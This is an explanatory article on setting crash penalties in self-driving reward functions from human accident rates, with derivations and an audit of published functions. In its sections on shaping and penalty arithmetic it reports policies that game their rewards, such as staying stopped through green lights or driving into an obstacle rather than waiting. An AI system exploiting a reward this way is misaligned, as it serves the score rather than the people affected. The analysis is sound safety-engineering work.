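# Specifying a reward function for self-driving cars: crash penalties from human accident rates, severity weights and owner-adjustable risk settings

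## What a driving reward function is and why its crash penalty sets the risk the car accepts

A reward function for a self-driving car is a rule that scores each moment of driving. The score is positive for getting nearer the destination and negative for a crash, running a red light or a violent swerve. Engineers use it in reinforcement learning, where a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and gradually shifts towards the ones that earn more reward. These rewards, rather than explicit rules, determine when the car brakes, how wide a gap it leaves and how often it risks a collision.

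What the training produces is a driving policy: the rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that turns what the car perceives into what it does, such as a steering angle and an acceleration, often ten times a second. Each step earns a reward r. The sum of the rewards over one trip of T steps is the return:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

The same policy gets a different return on different trips, because traffic, lights and pedestrians differ. Training tries to raise the expected return, which is the average over all the trips the car might make. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that even a perfect optimiser can do no better than the measure it optimises. Because the expected return is an average, a policy that makes many quick trips with an occasional disaster can score the same as one that makes many slow trips with none.

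Training algorithms usually apply a discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. At 0.99 per step and ten steps a second, a reward 23 seconds away counts for only a tenth as much as an immediate one. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox advises leaving discounting out of the definition of any task that ends, as a trip does, even if the algorithm uses it internally. The returns below are undiscounted sums.

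Cars that do not learn by reinforcement raise the same problem. In many of them, planning software generates candidate paths, scores each one with a cost function and chooses the path with the lowest cost. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed. PDM-Closed, a planner included in a 2026 benchmark by Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, predicts the surrounding traffic four seconds ahead and generates fifteen candidate trajectories at different target speeds. It then scores them for rule compliance, progress and comfort, and follows the best one. Someone still had to decide how to weigh those scores against each other. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) state in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that the faults they found in reward functions extend to the objective functions of planners.

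### What the number has to cover, and for whom

Knox and colleagues list what may matter about a drive: progress to the destination, time spent, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle and the passengers' experience. They also list its effects on people in other vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, the public body that maintains the road, pollution and the climate.

Published reward functions cover much less. Abouelazm and colleagues sorted the terms they found into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Many functions had no comfort term, and fuel and other running costs were consistently missing. An outcome the function omits has a weight of zero, so a car trained on it will give up any amount of that outcome for a small gain elsewhere. In *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) surveyed around 100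 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They also treat the balance between safety, comfort and efficiency as a central design choice.

Even progress, which seems simple, is hard to quantify. The obvious measure is the fraction of the route covered. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops exactly halfway with one that completes half its trips and never starts the others. Both average 50% progress, but they would choose the second car for their own commutes, as presumably would other commuters. Legal penalties are hard to quantify for a different reason, because fines, hours in court and time in prison have no common unit.

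The same paper also lists the groups whose interests count: passengers, buyers, taxi and ride-sharing firms, manufacturers, regulators, research funders, nearby pedestrians, cyclists and residents, and society at large. Their interests conflict most over crashes. A passenger saves a minute when the car takes a tighter gap, while the cyclist beside the car bears part of the risk and gains nothing. Knox and colleagues think the right weights may also vary by region and type of vehicle, so an ideal design might need many reward functions, or one that takes the context as an input.

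### A reward function in current use

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to put one on a real car. They used self-play, in which copies of one policy drive among each other in simulated traffic. Each car gets its own randomly drawn weights, within these ranges:

| Event | Reward |
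|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint on the route | +0.25 |
| Hitting another vehicle at v metres per second | −C × (1 + 0.1v), with C between 0 and 1 |
| Hitting the edge of the road | the same form, with its own weight |
| Crossing a red light's stop line | between 0 and −1 |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering harder than 3 m/s² | between 0 and −0.01 per step |
| Keeping near the lane's centre and pointing along it | very small amounts per step |
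| Moving along the road at 2.5 m/s or more | up to +0.00025 per step |

With C at its maximum of 1, a car that hits another at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) loses 2 points. Eight waypoints earn the same 2 points, and the waypoints lie about five seconds apart, so the direct penalty equals about forty seconds of driving. The full loss is larger, because at that weight a crash also ends the run and the car forfeits whatever it would have earned afterwards. The Tartu researchers randomised the weights to fill the simulated streets with varied drivers, and they don't think a collision is equivalent to forty seconds of driving, but the training uses no other measure of how bad a collision is.

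The table's rows also mix outcomes with hints. Arriving, colliding and running a red light are outcomes that people care about. Keeping to the exact centre of the lane doesn't matter in itself, but the table includes it as a hint because a car learns faster early in training if it stays near the centre. Researchers call such hints reward shaping. Knox's rule is to specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them, and to keep any hints in a separate function.

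Hints in the main function can change which behaviour scores best. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner et al., 2025) describes a popular reward that gives the car points for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. Policies sometimes learned to stay stopped through the green and wait for the next red, because points were easier to earn there. Most stopped doing this with more training, though the finished policy still slowed down when it approached a green light.

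### The arithmetic of a crash penalty

A small example in Knox's slides illustrates most of the argument. A car can complete its trip, which scores +10, crash, which scores −50, or never leave its parking space, which scores 0. These scores rank the outcomes as anyone would want, and the crash penalty looks suitably large next to the reward for arriving.

Now take a policy that arrives on 90% of its trips and crashes on the other 10%. Its expected return is

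0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 9 − 5 = +4

Parking scores 0, so the function ranks this policy above parking, though no passenger would agree. Five successful trips earn 50 points and one crash loses 50, so any policy that crashes less often than once in six trips scores better than staying at home. A commuter who makes two trips a day could have a crash nearly every third day, and the commute would still score above 0.

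The crash penalty of −50 matters only relative to the other two rewards. Multiplying all three by a thousand leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. When parking is worth zero, the break-even number of successful trips per crash is the size of the penalty divided by the reward for a trip.

Parking does not always score zero, though. Many designers subtract a little for every second that passes, to discourage dawdling, so a motionless car loses points too. Abouelazm and colleagues describe how a car stopped behind a fixed obstacle can build up a waiting penalty larger than the crash penalty, so that driving into the obstacle scores better than waiting.

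Under the +10/−50 function, training pushes towards fewer crashes even below the break-even crash rate, because a policy that arrives 99.9% of the time averages 9.94 points, while a hasty one that crashes on 10% of trips averages 4. But safer driving usually reduces the reward for a completed trip, and then the policy that scores higher depends on the size of the crash penalty. Suppose a more patient policy crashes on only 1% of trips but takes longer, so that a completed trip is worth 8 points instead of 10. With a crash at −50, the patient policy averages 7.42 and beats the hasty one's 4. With a crash at −5, the hasty policy averages 8.5 and the patient one 7.87. For the same two policies on the same road, the order flips at a penalty of 12.

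Distelzweig and colleagues tested the effect on a trained policy that takes its reward weights as inputs, so they could change one weight while keeping the others fixed. They cut the collision weight from 3 to 0.3 in 1,000 scenarios with many interactions with other traffic. The share of scenarios with an at-fault collision rose from 3.7% to 4.9%, and the average speed rose by 0.21 metres per second.

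The tenfold cut raised collisions by a third, a real but small effect for a cut that size. This is partly because the penalty also includes a tenth of the car's speed, so at the policy's average of about 9 metres per second the total fell only from 3.9 to 1.2. A crash also ended the run, which removed the chance of earning the goal reward. A separate penalty for closing in too fast on the car ahead stayed in force. Some of the collisions presumably came from lack of skill, which no penalty can correct while the car is driving.

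The Tartu results show the same trend more sharply. Pairs in which both cars had collision weights below 0.1 made up 1% of the pairs on the road but 8% of the collisions. However, raising the weight for hitting the road edge above 0.25 made no further difference. The penalty sets how much risk is worth taking for progress, but a trained car's crash rate also depends on its training.

Designers can also make the car too cautious. *DriveMind* (2025) includes a baseline reward that penalizes collisions but gives nothing for progress. The best strategy under this reward is often to stay still, and one of the algorithms trained with it settled at close to zero speed.

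Jaeger and colleagues made their crash penalty tiny because an untrained policy crashes constantly, and a heavy penalty would teach it not to set off. A full route is worth 100 points, and a collision ends the trip and subtracts 1. The main deterrent is losing the points for the rest of the route. But a car that crashes halfway still keeps 49 points, against 0 for never leaving, and the deterrent shrinks as the car nears its destination. With 95% of the route done, a crash loses the car 6 points. This may be a sensible way to train a policy, but it would be indefensible as a measure of how bad a crash is.

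### Three decisions

Whoever writes the reward function has to choose the size of the crash penalty. Intuition is a poor guide, since in the example a penalty of −50 against a reward of +10 looked severe but allowed a crash in every six trips. The penalty has to be calculated from a crash rate that somebody is prepared to defend.

The designer must also decide how the penalty varies with harm. The simplest published functions subtract the same amount for every collision. Abouelazm and colleagues object that this penalizes a low-speed bump as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some functions scale the penalty with impact speed, as the Tartu function does, or set it by what the car hits.

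Someone must also decide who may change the collision weight. In older designs this question hardly arose, because the weights could not be changed separately once the network was trained. In the systems from Tartu and from Distelzweig and colleagues, the collision weight stays adjustable after training. Distelzweig and colleagues made a single network drive aggressively, normally or cautiously by feeding it different weights, with the aggressive driver's collision weight set to a tenth of the normal one. A carmaker could keep control of the weight, a regulator could fix it, or the owner could change it in a settings menu. Whoever controls it also sets part of the risk for people outside the car.

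## Choosing the human crash rate to measure against

A benchmark crash rate is the number of crashes human drivers have per mile driven. It depends on which crashes, roads and drivers researchers include. US estimates range from about 65 crashes per million miles to less than 0.02. The high figure probably includes very minor contacts on San Francisco streets, while the low one covers only fatal crashes. A designer who mistakenly used the high figure as the benchmark for fatal crashes could accept one every 15,000 miles.

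### Crashes per mile and crashed vehicles per mile

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates in its *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) that police recorded 6.18 million crashes in 2024, while Americans drove 3.29 trillion miles. That is 1.88 crashes per million miles, of which 0.51 caused injuries but no deaths and 0.011 were fatal.

Those rates describe the road system, but a reward function scores one car. Suppose two cars each drive a million miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in two million miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in one million. The appropriate figure for a single car is therefore the crashed-vehicle rate, the number of vehicles in crashes per mile driven.

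The nonprofit National Safety Council estimates that 10.9 million vehicles were in crashes in 2024. That is 3.32 crashed vehicles per million miles, including 0.93 in non-fatal injury crashes and 0.0169 in fatal ones. The 241 million licensed drivers averaged about 13,700 miles each that year. At that mileage, the average driver is in a police-reported crash about once in 22 years and in a fatal one about once in 4,300 years.

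A common mistake is to confuse crashes per mile with crashed vehicles per mile. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, found five earlier studies that compared the crashes of individual automated cars with human crashes per mile. The average crash in their 2022 data involved 1.78 vehicles, so the error made human drivers look much safer than they were. A designer who wants a car no worse than the average human driver, but uses the crash rate of 1.88 instead of the crashed-vehicle rate of 3.32, will hold the car to a standard nearly twice as strict as intended.

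The lower number is still useful to a designer who wants to penalize only crashes the car causes. If each crash has one driver who is mainly responsible, drivers cause crashes at the same rate as crashes occur, 1.88 per million miles. The benchmarks below count every crash a car is in, whoever caused it.

### Crashes that nobody reports

Scanlon and colleagues used an NHTSA estimate that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of non-fatal injury crashes are not reported to police. Correcting for this raises the national injury-crash rate on ordinary streets from 1.21 to 1.76 crashed vehicles per million miles.

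For crashes of any severity, the correction is larger than the police-reported rate itself. That rate is 4.10 on the same streets. It rises to 8.94 with the 60% estimate and to 19.8 with a rival estimate of 84%, which comes from a study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving with cameras and sensors. Scanlon and colleagues call this the least certain of their benchmarks, and a penalty that might be off by a factor of two seems hard to defend.

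The figure of 65 comes from a study of recorded driving by Carol Flannagan and colleagues at the University of Michigan. They studied 5.6 million miles, mostly by ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco, and found 64.9 crashes per million miles. PR Newswire's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* notes that they left out selected faster roads, such as those with limits above 35 miles per hour. They had good reason to collect new data. UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023) explains that national files show the kind of place where crashes happen but not how many miles people drive in such places, and that the files omit crashes police did not record.

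However, Scanlon and colleagues could not tell how severe a collision had to be for the Michigan team to count it as a crash. Their own San Francisco estimates for crashes causing any damage were 10.5 and 17.6. General Motors and its robotaxi company Cruise supported the Michigan study, and Cruise's *Human ridehail crash rate benchmark* describes the result as the company's foundational benchmark for its driverless fleet. A benchmark without a clear threshold is of little use for setting a penalty, because the designer does not know which events to penalize.

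More severe crashes have better records, and Scanlon and colleagues recommend using those in which an airbag deploys, someone is seriously hurt or someone dies. But when San Francisco's health department compared hospital and police files, it found no police report for 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants and 28% of severely injured pedestrians. A serious-injury benchmark built from police files is therefore probably too low, which would make the car's target stricter than the designer meant.

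Scanlon and colleagues advise against using tow-away crashes, since an automated car may need a tow just because a sensor broke. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) supports this advice with federal crash reports. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, and the other party's vehicle was towed in 159.

Injury rates are also harder to compare because a human-driven car always has someone aboard, and a driverless car may not. Jang found that 52% of the driverless vehicles in crashes were empty, and that this accounted for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven crashes in how often someone was hurt. A privately owned car will usually carry its owner, but it may also drive off alone to park. An injury benchmark suits only its occupied trips, because the same driving would look safer with no one aboard to be hurt.

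### Roads, cities and streets

Robotaxis in the 2022 data did not use freeways, so Scanlon and colleagues removed freeway driving from the human figures. This raised the national police-reported crash rate for passenger vehicles by 19%, from 3.43 to 4.10. The rate rose 10% in the Phoenix area and 33% in San Francisco. Leaving out trucks and motorcycles had already added 4%. For a private car that also uses freeways, the designer should include freeway driving in the human rate.

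The human crash rate depends more on the city than on the type of road. San Francisco's corrected injury rate was 5.82 crashed vehicles per million miles, 3.3 times the national rate of 1.76, while the rate around Phoenix was almost the same as the national rate.

Scanlon and colleagues all worked for Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, and a high human benchmark makes the company's cars look better. There is an independent check. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, worked out human rates for the same cities at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. Their figures for non-fatal injury crashes in 2021–24 differ a good deal from the current ones on Waymo's safety page:

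| Injury crashes, crashed vehicles per million miles | Phoenix | Los Angeles | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 1.95 | 2.49 | 6.71 |
| Waymo, without the correction for unreported crashes | 1.33 | 1.69 | 4.56 |
| Teoh and colleagues | 1.33 | 1.73 | 1.27 |

Removing the 32% correction (middle row) accounts for nearly all of the difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles. Teoh and colleagues didn't need that correction because they adjusted the robotaxi data instead, reading the robotaxi reports and dropping the bumps that a reasonable person would not have reported to police.

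In San Francisco a gap of more than threefold remains, probably because of geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanized area around the city, whereas Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use most. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, uses an earlier analysis of a San Francisco fleet to show that such weighting can matter a lot even within one county. During early testing the fleet drove in areas where the human crash rate was below the county average. After the commercial launch it moved to busier areas, and its benchmark rose to more than 30% above that average. Both figures are valid, but a privately owned car in the suburbs needs a different benchmark from a taxi downtown.

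Time of day should matter too, but the mileage data do not allow a correction for it. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers'. They could not turn those shares into crash rates because they did not know how many miles each group drove at night.

Newer cars crash less than the average car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo's property-damage claims were 88% below those of all human-driven cars and 86% below those of the latest models with driver-assistance systems. Injury claims were 92% and 90% lower, respectively. This implies that people in the newest cars have roughly 14% fewer damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, though rounding in the percentages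 could shift these estimates by several points. People who buy new cars may also drive differently. A carmaker replacing a buyer's present car with an automated one should arguably start from the rate for new cars.

The choice of baseline year affects the death rate more than the crash rate. NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024* gives 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022 and 1.19 in 2024, while police-reported crashes per mile barely changed. The agency's estimate for 2025 is 1.10, according to Overdrive's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025*. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives 1.02 for the first half of 2026, but that is not comparable with a full-year rate. The rate for the first half of 2025 was 1.05, lower than the estimate for the whole year.

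### The average driver and the sober one

All these rates are averages that include drivers who are drunk, texting or racing. NHTSA attributes 30% of the deaths in 2024 to crashes involving a driver over the alcohol limit, and 29% to crashes involving a speeding driver. The two groups overlap, so the shares can't be added.

Removing drunk drivers, who make up 20% of drivers in fatal crashes according to NHTSA, lowers the fatal crashed-vehicle rate from 0.0169 to about 0.0135 per million miles. The true rate for sober drivers is slightly higher, because the miles that drunk people drove should be removed too. Subtracting 30% would remove too much, because a sober driver can be hit by a drunk one, and that crash belongs in the sober driver's record.

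Attention is harder to take into account, since nobody records how many miles people drive while distracted. Scanlon and colleagues mention two benchmarks based on an ideal driver. One is a model of a person who is always attentive, used to judge responses to imminent collisions. The other is a crash rate that Noah Goodall adjusted to describe a driver free of error and impairment. They think such benchmarks may be closer to what society expects of a machine, but point out that they cannot measure how much a technology would improve current road safety, since most of the drivers it replaces are not ideal. Teoh and colleagues also distinguish between how people drive and how well a person could drive, and regard both as legitimate comparisons.

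### The careful and competent driver in law

Legislators have mostly preferred a good driver to an average one as the benchmark. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for those vehicles to make roads in Great Britain safer. The wording resembles the existing test for careless driving, which is driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. The Act became law in May 2024, but much of it depends on later regulations, and in 2025 the government planned to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

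"Careful and competent" describes how someone drives, but it does not specify a crash rate. Such drivers do crash, and no one keeps statistics on them as a group. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, comes closest to defining such a driver in numbers. In its model of another car cutting in, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 60 km/h, the car travels 19 metres before braking starts. The automated system must avoid any such collision that this driver could have avoided.

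A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems, which the responsible working party approved in draft in January 2026, also refers to a competent and careful driver. A reward function's designer can use these rules as tests of particular situations. But a car could pass them all and still crash too often in situations no one thought to test, so the designer also needs a crash rate.

### "No worse than the average" and its critics

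In 2017 a German government ethics commission concluded that automated driving is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving. The commission called this a positive balance of risks, and engineers now call it positive risk balance. The argument for this standard is that if an automated car is safer than the driver it replaces, every mile it drives lowers the expected number of deaths, while waiting for a better car keeps the less safe human driving in the meantime.

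In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation simulated many possible futures to compare allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly every case, and in some cases hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, disputes this benchmark in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) and in later work with the lawyer William Widen. One of Koopman's objections is that a good average can hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Traffic crashes killed 39,254 people in the United States in 2024, including 7,080 pedestrians. If a self-driving fleet doubled pedestrian deaths but halved all others, total deaths would fall by 23% and the fleet would still meet the benchmark.

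Another objection, from Koopman and Widen, is that a computer driver should owe the same duty of care as a human driver. If a reasonable person would have avoided a crash, they argue, the manufacturer should be liable for it, however many other crashes the fleet prevented. A court likewise does not excuse a human driver for running a red light on the grounds that their record is otherwise excellent. Koopman also objects that an average that includes drunk drivers is a low standard, and that deaths are so rare that nobody can know at launch whether a car meets the standard for them.

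Supporters of the average have reasonable answers to some of these objections. The transfer of risk is a reason to set a separate benchmark for each group of road users, and the data to do so exist. In the cities Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers off the freeways had 0.08 police-reported crashes with pedestrians per million miles, and 0.05 each with cyclists and motorcyclists. Holding a maker liable for a negligent crash is also compatible with asking whether the fleet saves lives. The British Act calls for both careful driving and safer roads overall.

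The doubt about launch is harder to answer because Kalra and Groves assumed that regulators would know how safe the cars were, when in practice regulators have to estimate it. Bad early crashes can also end a programme that was supposed to save lives later. Teoh and colleagues recall that two notorious crashes damaged public confidence and shut down the programmes at Uber and Cruise. On balance, the average human crash rate looks right as the worst rate a designer should accept, but too lax as a target.

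A reward function with a single crash penalty builds in positive risk balance, whether or not its designer considered it, because expected return is an average. Such a function also does not distinguish a negligent crash from an unlucky one.

### How much safer people want the cars to be

Surveys suggest that the public wants self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked residents of Tianjin, China, which levels of risk they would accept (*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, 2019). The answers implied that self-driving cars should be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Waymo's record for injury crashes already meets that standard when measured against Waymo's own benchmark.

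People want self-driving cars to be safer than the average driver partly because they think they are safer than average themselves. Someone who believes they crash half as often as other people would see a car that matches the average as twice as dangerous as their own driving. Michael Nees (2019) found that most participants considered themselves safer than the average driver and wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they were. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) reached a similar conclusion and gave general distrust of algorithms as another cause.

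These answers are weak evidence for any exact multiple. Few people can picture how rare one fatal crash in 59 million miles is, and what they tell a researcher may not match what they do when a robotaxi is cheaper than a taxi. They also answer as passengers or buyers, while pedestrians bear some of the risk without choosing it. Still, the answers show some public support for dividing the average rate by four or five, but not for using the average itself.

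### Rates for later calculations

The table gives crashed vehicles per million miles. Each row includes the worse crashes below it, except that an airbag can deploy without anyone being hurt. Adding the rows together would therefore count some crashes more than once. Injury rates count a crash if anyone in it was hurt, including people outside the car. For a privately owned car that uses all kinds of road, the 2024 national column is the natural starting point. The designer can then lower its rates to reflect a sober driver, a newer car or a public demand for more safety, as long as they state the adjustment.

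| Kind of crash | All US roads and vehicles, 2024: National Safety Council | US passenger vehicles on surface streets, 2022: Scanlon and colleagues | Robotaxi cities without freeways, 2021–24: Teoh and colleagues | Streets that robotaxis use: Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any damage, reported or not | – | 8.94 to 19.8 | – | – |
| Police-reported | 3.32 | 4.10 | 4.06 | – |
| Any injury, corrected for unreported crashes | 1.39 | 1.76 | – | 3.77 |
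| Any injury, as reported | 0.95 | 1.21 | 1.51 | – |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | – | 0.97 | – | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | – | 0.11 | – | 0.21 |
| Fatal | 0.0169 | 0.0180 | 0.022 | – |

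## Converting a crash rate into a penalty

A designer can calculate a crash penalty from one judgement about how often a car would have to crash before people would do better to leave it parked. A reward function's indifference point is the crash rate at which it scores driving and parking equally. Knox and colleagues used indifference points to test other researchers' published reward functions. A designer can instead choose the crash rate and solve for the penalty that makes the two scores equal.

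The method comes from utility theory. Given a good outcome, a bad one and one in between, there is some probability of success at which a person with consistent preferences is indifferent between gambling on the good outcome at the risk of the bad one and having the middle outcome for certain. In driving, the gamble is between arriving and crashing on the way, and the certain outcome is staying parked. People make this comparison when they decide not to drive in severe weather.

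### The derivation

Suppose a completed trip of length d earns a reward S, which builds up evenly along the route, and a parked car earns 0. A car that crashes halfway has earned S/2 and then loses the penalty C, so its trip scores S/2 − C. If the car crashes on a fraction q of its trips, its expected return is

(1 − q) × S + q × (S/2 − C)

At the indifference point this equals 0, the score for parking. Solving for C gives

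C = S × [(1 − q)/q + 1/2]

The term (1 − q)/q is the number of completed trips per crash, and the 1/2 is the half trip that ended in the crash. The bracket therefore counts how many trip lengths the car drives per crash. Multiplying it by d gives the distance per crash, K:

K = d × [(1 − q)/q + 1/2]

Combining the two equations leaves

C = (S/d) × K

S/d is the reward per kilometre, so the penalty for a crash should equal the reward for driving the distance between crashes at the crash rate where driving stops being worthwhile.

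The length of the trip and the location of the crash don't affect the result, as long as the reward builds up evenly. A car that crashed after 90% of the route would collect more reward before the penalty, but it would also add more distance to K, and the two changes cancel.

The formula agrees with the earlier example, in which a completed trip scored +10 and a trip that ended in a crash scored −50. If the car had earned 5 points before it crashed, the penalty itself was 55. Dividing 55 by 10 points per trip gives 5.5 trip lengths per crash, or five completed trips and the half trip that ended in the crash.

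### A 10 km trip

Let a 10 km trip earn 10 points, or one point per kilometre. The benchmark for police-reported crashes in 2024 was 3.32 crashed vehicles per million miles, which is one crash per 485,000 km for each car. The penalty is then

C = (10/10) × 485,000 = 485,000 points

If a car crashes once in about 48,500 trips, this penalty cancels out the reward from its other trips. The earlier penalty of 50 points is almost ten thousand times too small.

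The penalty depends on the benchmark chosen. The table uses the National Safety Council's 2024 rates, with the injury rate corrected for unreported crashes. The reward is one point per kilometre, so the penalty in points equals the average number of kilometres between crashes.

| What the function penalizes | Crashed vehicles per million miles | Kilometres per crash, and penalty in points |
|---|---|---|
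| Police-reported crashes, at the average human rate | 3.32 | 485,000 |
| Police-reported crashes, at a fifth of that rate | 0.66 | 2.4 million |
| Crashes with any injury | 1.39 | 1.2 million |
| Fatal crashes | 0.0169 | 95 million |

Each row is for a function that penalizes only that kind of crash, so a designer cannot simply combine two of the penalties in one function. At average human crash rates, the penalty for police-reported crashes subtracts an average of one point per kilometre, and so does the penalty for fatal crashes. With both, an average driver would lose two points for every point earned, and the car would have to be twice as safe as intended to break even.

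### Getting the inputs right

The penalty has to apply to the same kind of event that the benchmark counts. Simulators usually register any contact as a collision, while the 485,000 km figure covers only police-reported crashes. On surface streets, crashes of any severity are roughly two to five times as common as police-reported ones. A designer who subtracts 485,000 points for every scrape therefore sets a standard two to five times stricter than the average human driver's record.

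S must also be the net reward for a trip, counting every other term in the function. If the 10 km trip earns 10 points for progress but usually loses 4 for time and hard braking, S is 6 and the penalty falls to 291,000. The designer should set the other weights first and recalculate the penalty whenever one of them changes.

Parking may not score 0 either. If a parked car scores P, the formula becomes, to a close approximation when crashes are rare,

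C = ((S − P)/d) × K

A function that deducts points for waiting makes P negative, so keeping the same standard requires a larger crash penalty. David Isele and colleagues (2018) trained a car to cross intersections with a reward of +1 for arriving, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. In the calculation by Knox and colleagues, a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and scores 0.8, while a car that never moves reaches the 20-second limit and scores −1. The function breaks even at one collision per 0.11 km. If waiting had no penalty, the same collision penalty would break even at one collision per 0.26 km.

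Training software can shrink a correct crash penalty. Some programs clip every reward to a narrow range, often −1 to 1, to keep learning stable. Knox warns about this with the example of a function that gives +1 for arriving and −1,000,000 for a collision. Clipping to that range changes the collision penalty to −1, the same size as the reward for arriving.

### The audit of published reward functions

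Knox and colleagues released their audit in 2021, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published it in 2023. They surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in full, which took a lot of correspondence because only one of the ten described its task completely. They could test nine of the ten reward functions, but in the remaining paper's simulated task, a collision appeared to be impossible.

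Before calculating any break-even rates, they tried an easier test, comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Nobody would choose the certain crash, so a sound reward function has to score it lower, but seven of the nine reward functions scored it higher.

The test depends on assumptions about speed and trip length. Where a paper didn't specify these, the auditors generally chose values that earned the car as much reward as possible, which favours driving over parking. But none of the seven results was close. In every case the crash scored at least 175 points and parking scored at most 25.

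The functions failed for different reasons. In the reward published with the CARLA simulator in 2017, the car earned one point per metre and lost 0.00002 points for total collision damage. It lost 2 points for leaving its lane completely, which was 100,000 times the collision penalty. Jianyu Chen and colleagues (2019) subtracted 10 points for a collision, which a car driving at the speed that earned the most points regained in about two tenths of a second.

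The problem with a reward function by Wang and colleagues (2020) was that a parked car scored −3,711 points, while one that crashed scored +175. The car lost 50 points for either a collision or running out of time, and it also lost points for as long as it stayed below the desired speed.

Only the function by Isele and colleagues and one called LeTS-Drive passed this test. LeTS-Drive, by Cai and colleagues (2019), was for driving slowly through crowds, and its penalty is less severe than it looks. The car lost 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for hitting a pedestrian or an obstacle at v metres per second, or about 2,300 points at its average speed, roughly walking pace. But trips were only 40 metres long, and a car that didn't move lost 120 points before time ran out, compared with 31 for one that completed the trip. Driving therefore scored the same as staying still at about one collision per 25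 completed trips, or one per 1.02 km.

Knox and colleagues compared these distances with three kinds of human driver. For two of them, they used crash rates by age from the AAA Foundation's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), which covers 2014 and 2015. The rates count drivers involved in police-reported crashes per mile driven, so they are suitable for judging a single car. Drivers aged 16 and 17 had the highest rate. Knox and colleagues used drivers in their fifties for the safe end of the scale, although the AAA Foundation found those in their sixties safest on most measures.

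The third driver was a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. No one had measured that driver's crash rate directly, but Peck and colleagues estimated that a crash is 37 times as likely with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more, so Knox and colleagues multiplied the teenage crash rate by 37. They reasoned that society allows 16-year-olds to drive and forbids drunk driving, so the crash rate it will tolerate probably lies between the sober teenager's and the drunk one's. They call these very rough bounds.

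None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than the drunk teenager's. Even the strictest, LeTS-Drive, scored driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the reward functions penalized every collision while the human rates include only police-reported ones. Correcting for that would shrink the gap by a factor of about five at most, leaving a factor of 400.

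The functions date from 2017 to 2020 and come from research projects, one of which used a racing video game, where road safety standards do not apply. The penalties were low because of how researchers chose them. In all eight papers whose authors described their design process, they had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. A penalty chosen this way reflects what helped a particular algorithm learn and takes no account of the harm a crash does.

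### A 2026 function and its hidden penalty

The same test works on the Tartu reward function of Sisask and colleagues. With the collision weight C at its maximum of 1, a crash at 10 metres per second costs 2 points, as much as eight waypoints earn. Where 10 metres per second is also the speed limit, the waypoints lie about 50 metres apart. The car therefore earns 5 points per kilometre, and the break-even distance is

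K = 2/5 = 0.4 km per collision

At 50 km/h, the waypoints are further apart and the penalty is higher, so K is 0.66 km. The small rewards for moving and for keeping to the lane reduce both distances by about a tenth. The function would need a C of about 1.2 million to break even at 485,000 km.

The formula omits the rewards a car loses when a collision ends its run, which happens when C is 0.5 or more. A car with eight waypoints still ahead loses another 2 points, which doubles the total penalty. On a 10 km trip scored at the same rate, a car that crashed at the start would lose 50 points of future reward, 25 times the explicit penalty.

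This hidden penalty gives a moving car a reason to avoid crashing, but the break-even distance is still 0.4 km. A parked car doesn't earn the points that a crashed car misses either, so losing them cannot make driving score worse than parking.

### Three million kilometres on a small penalty

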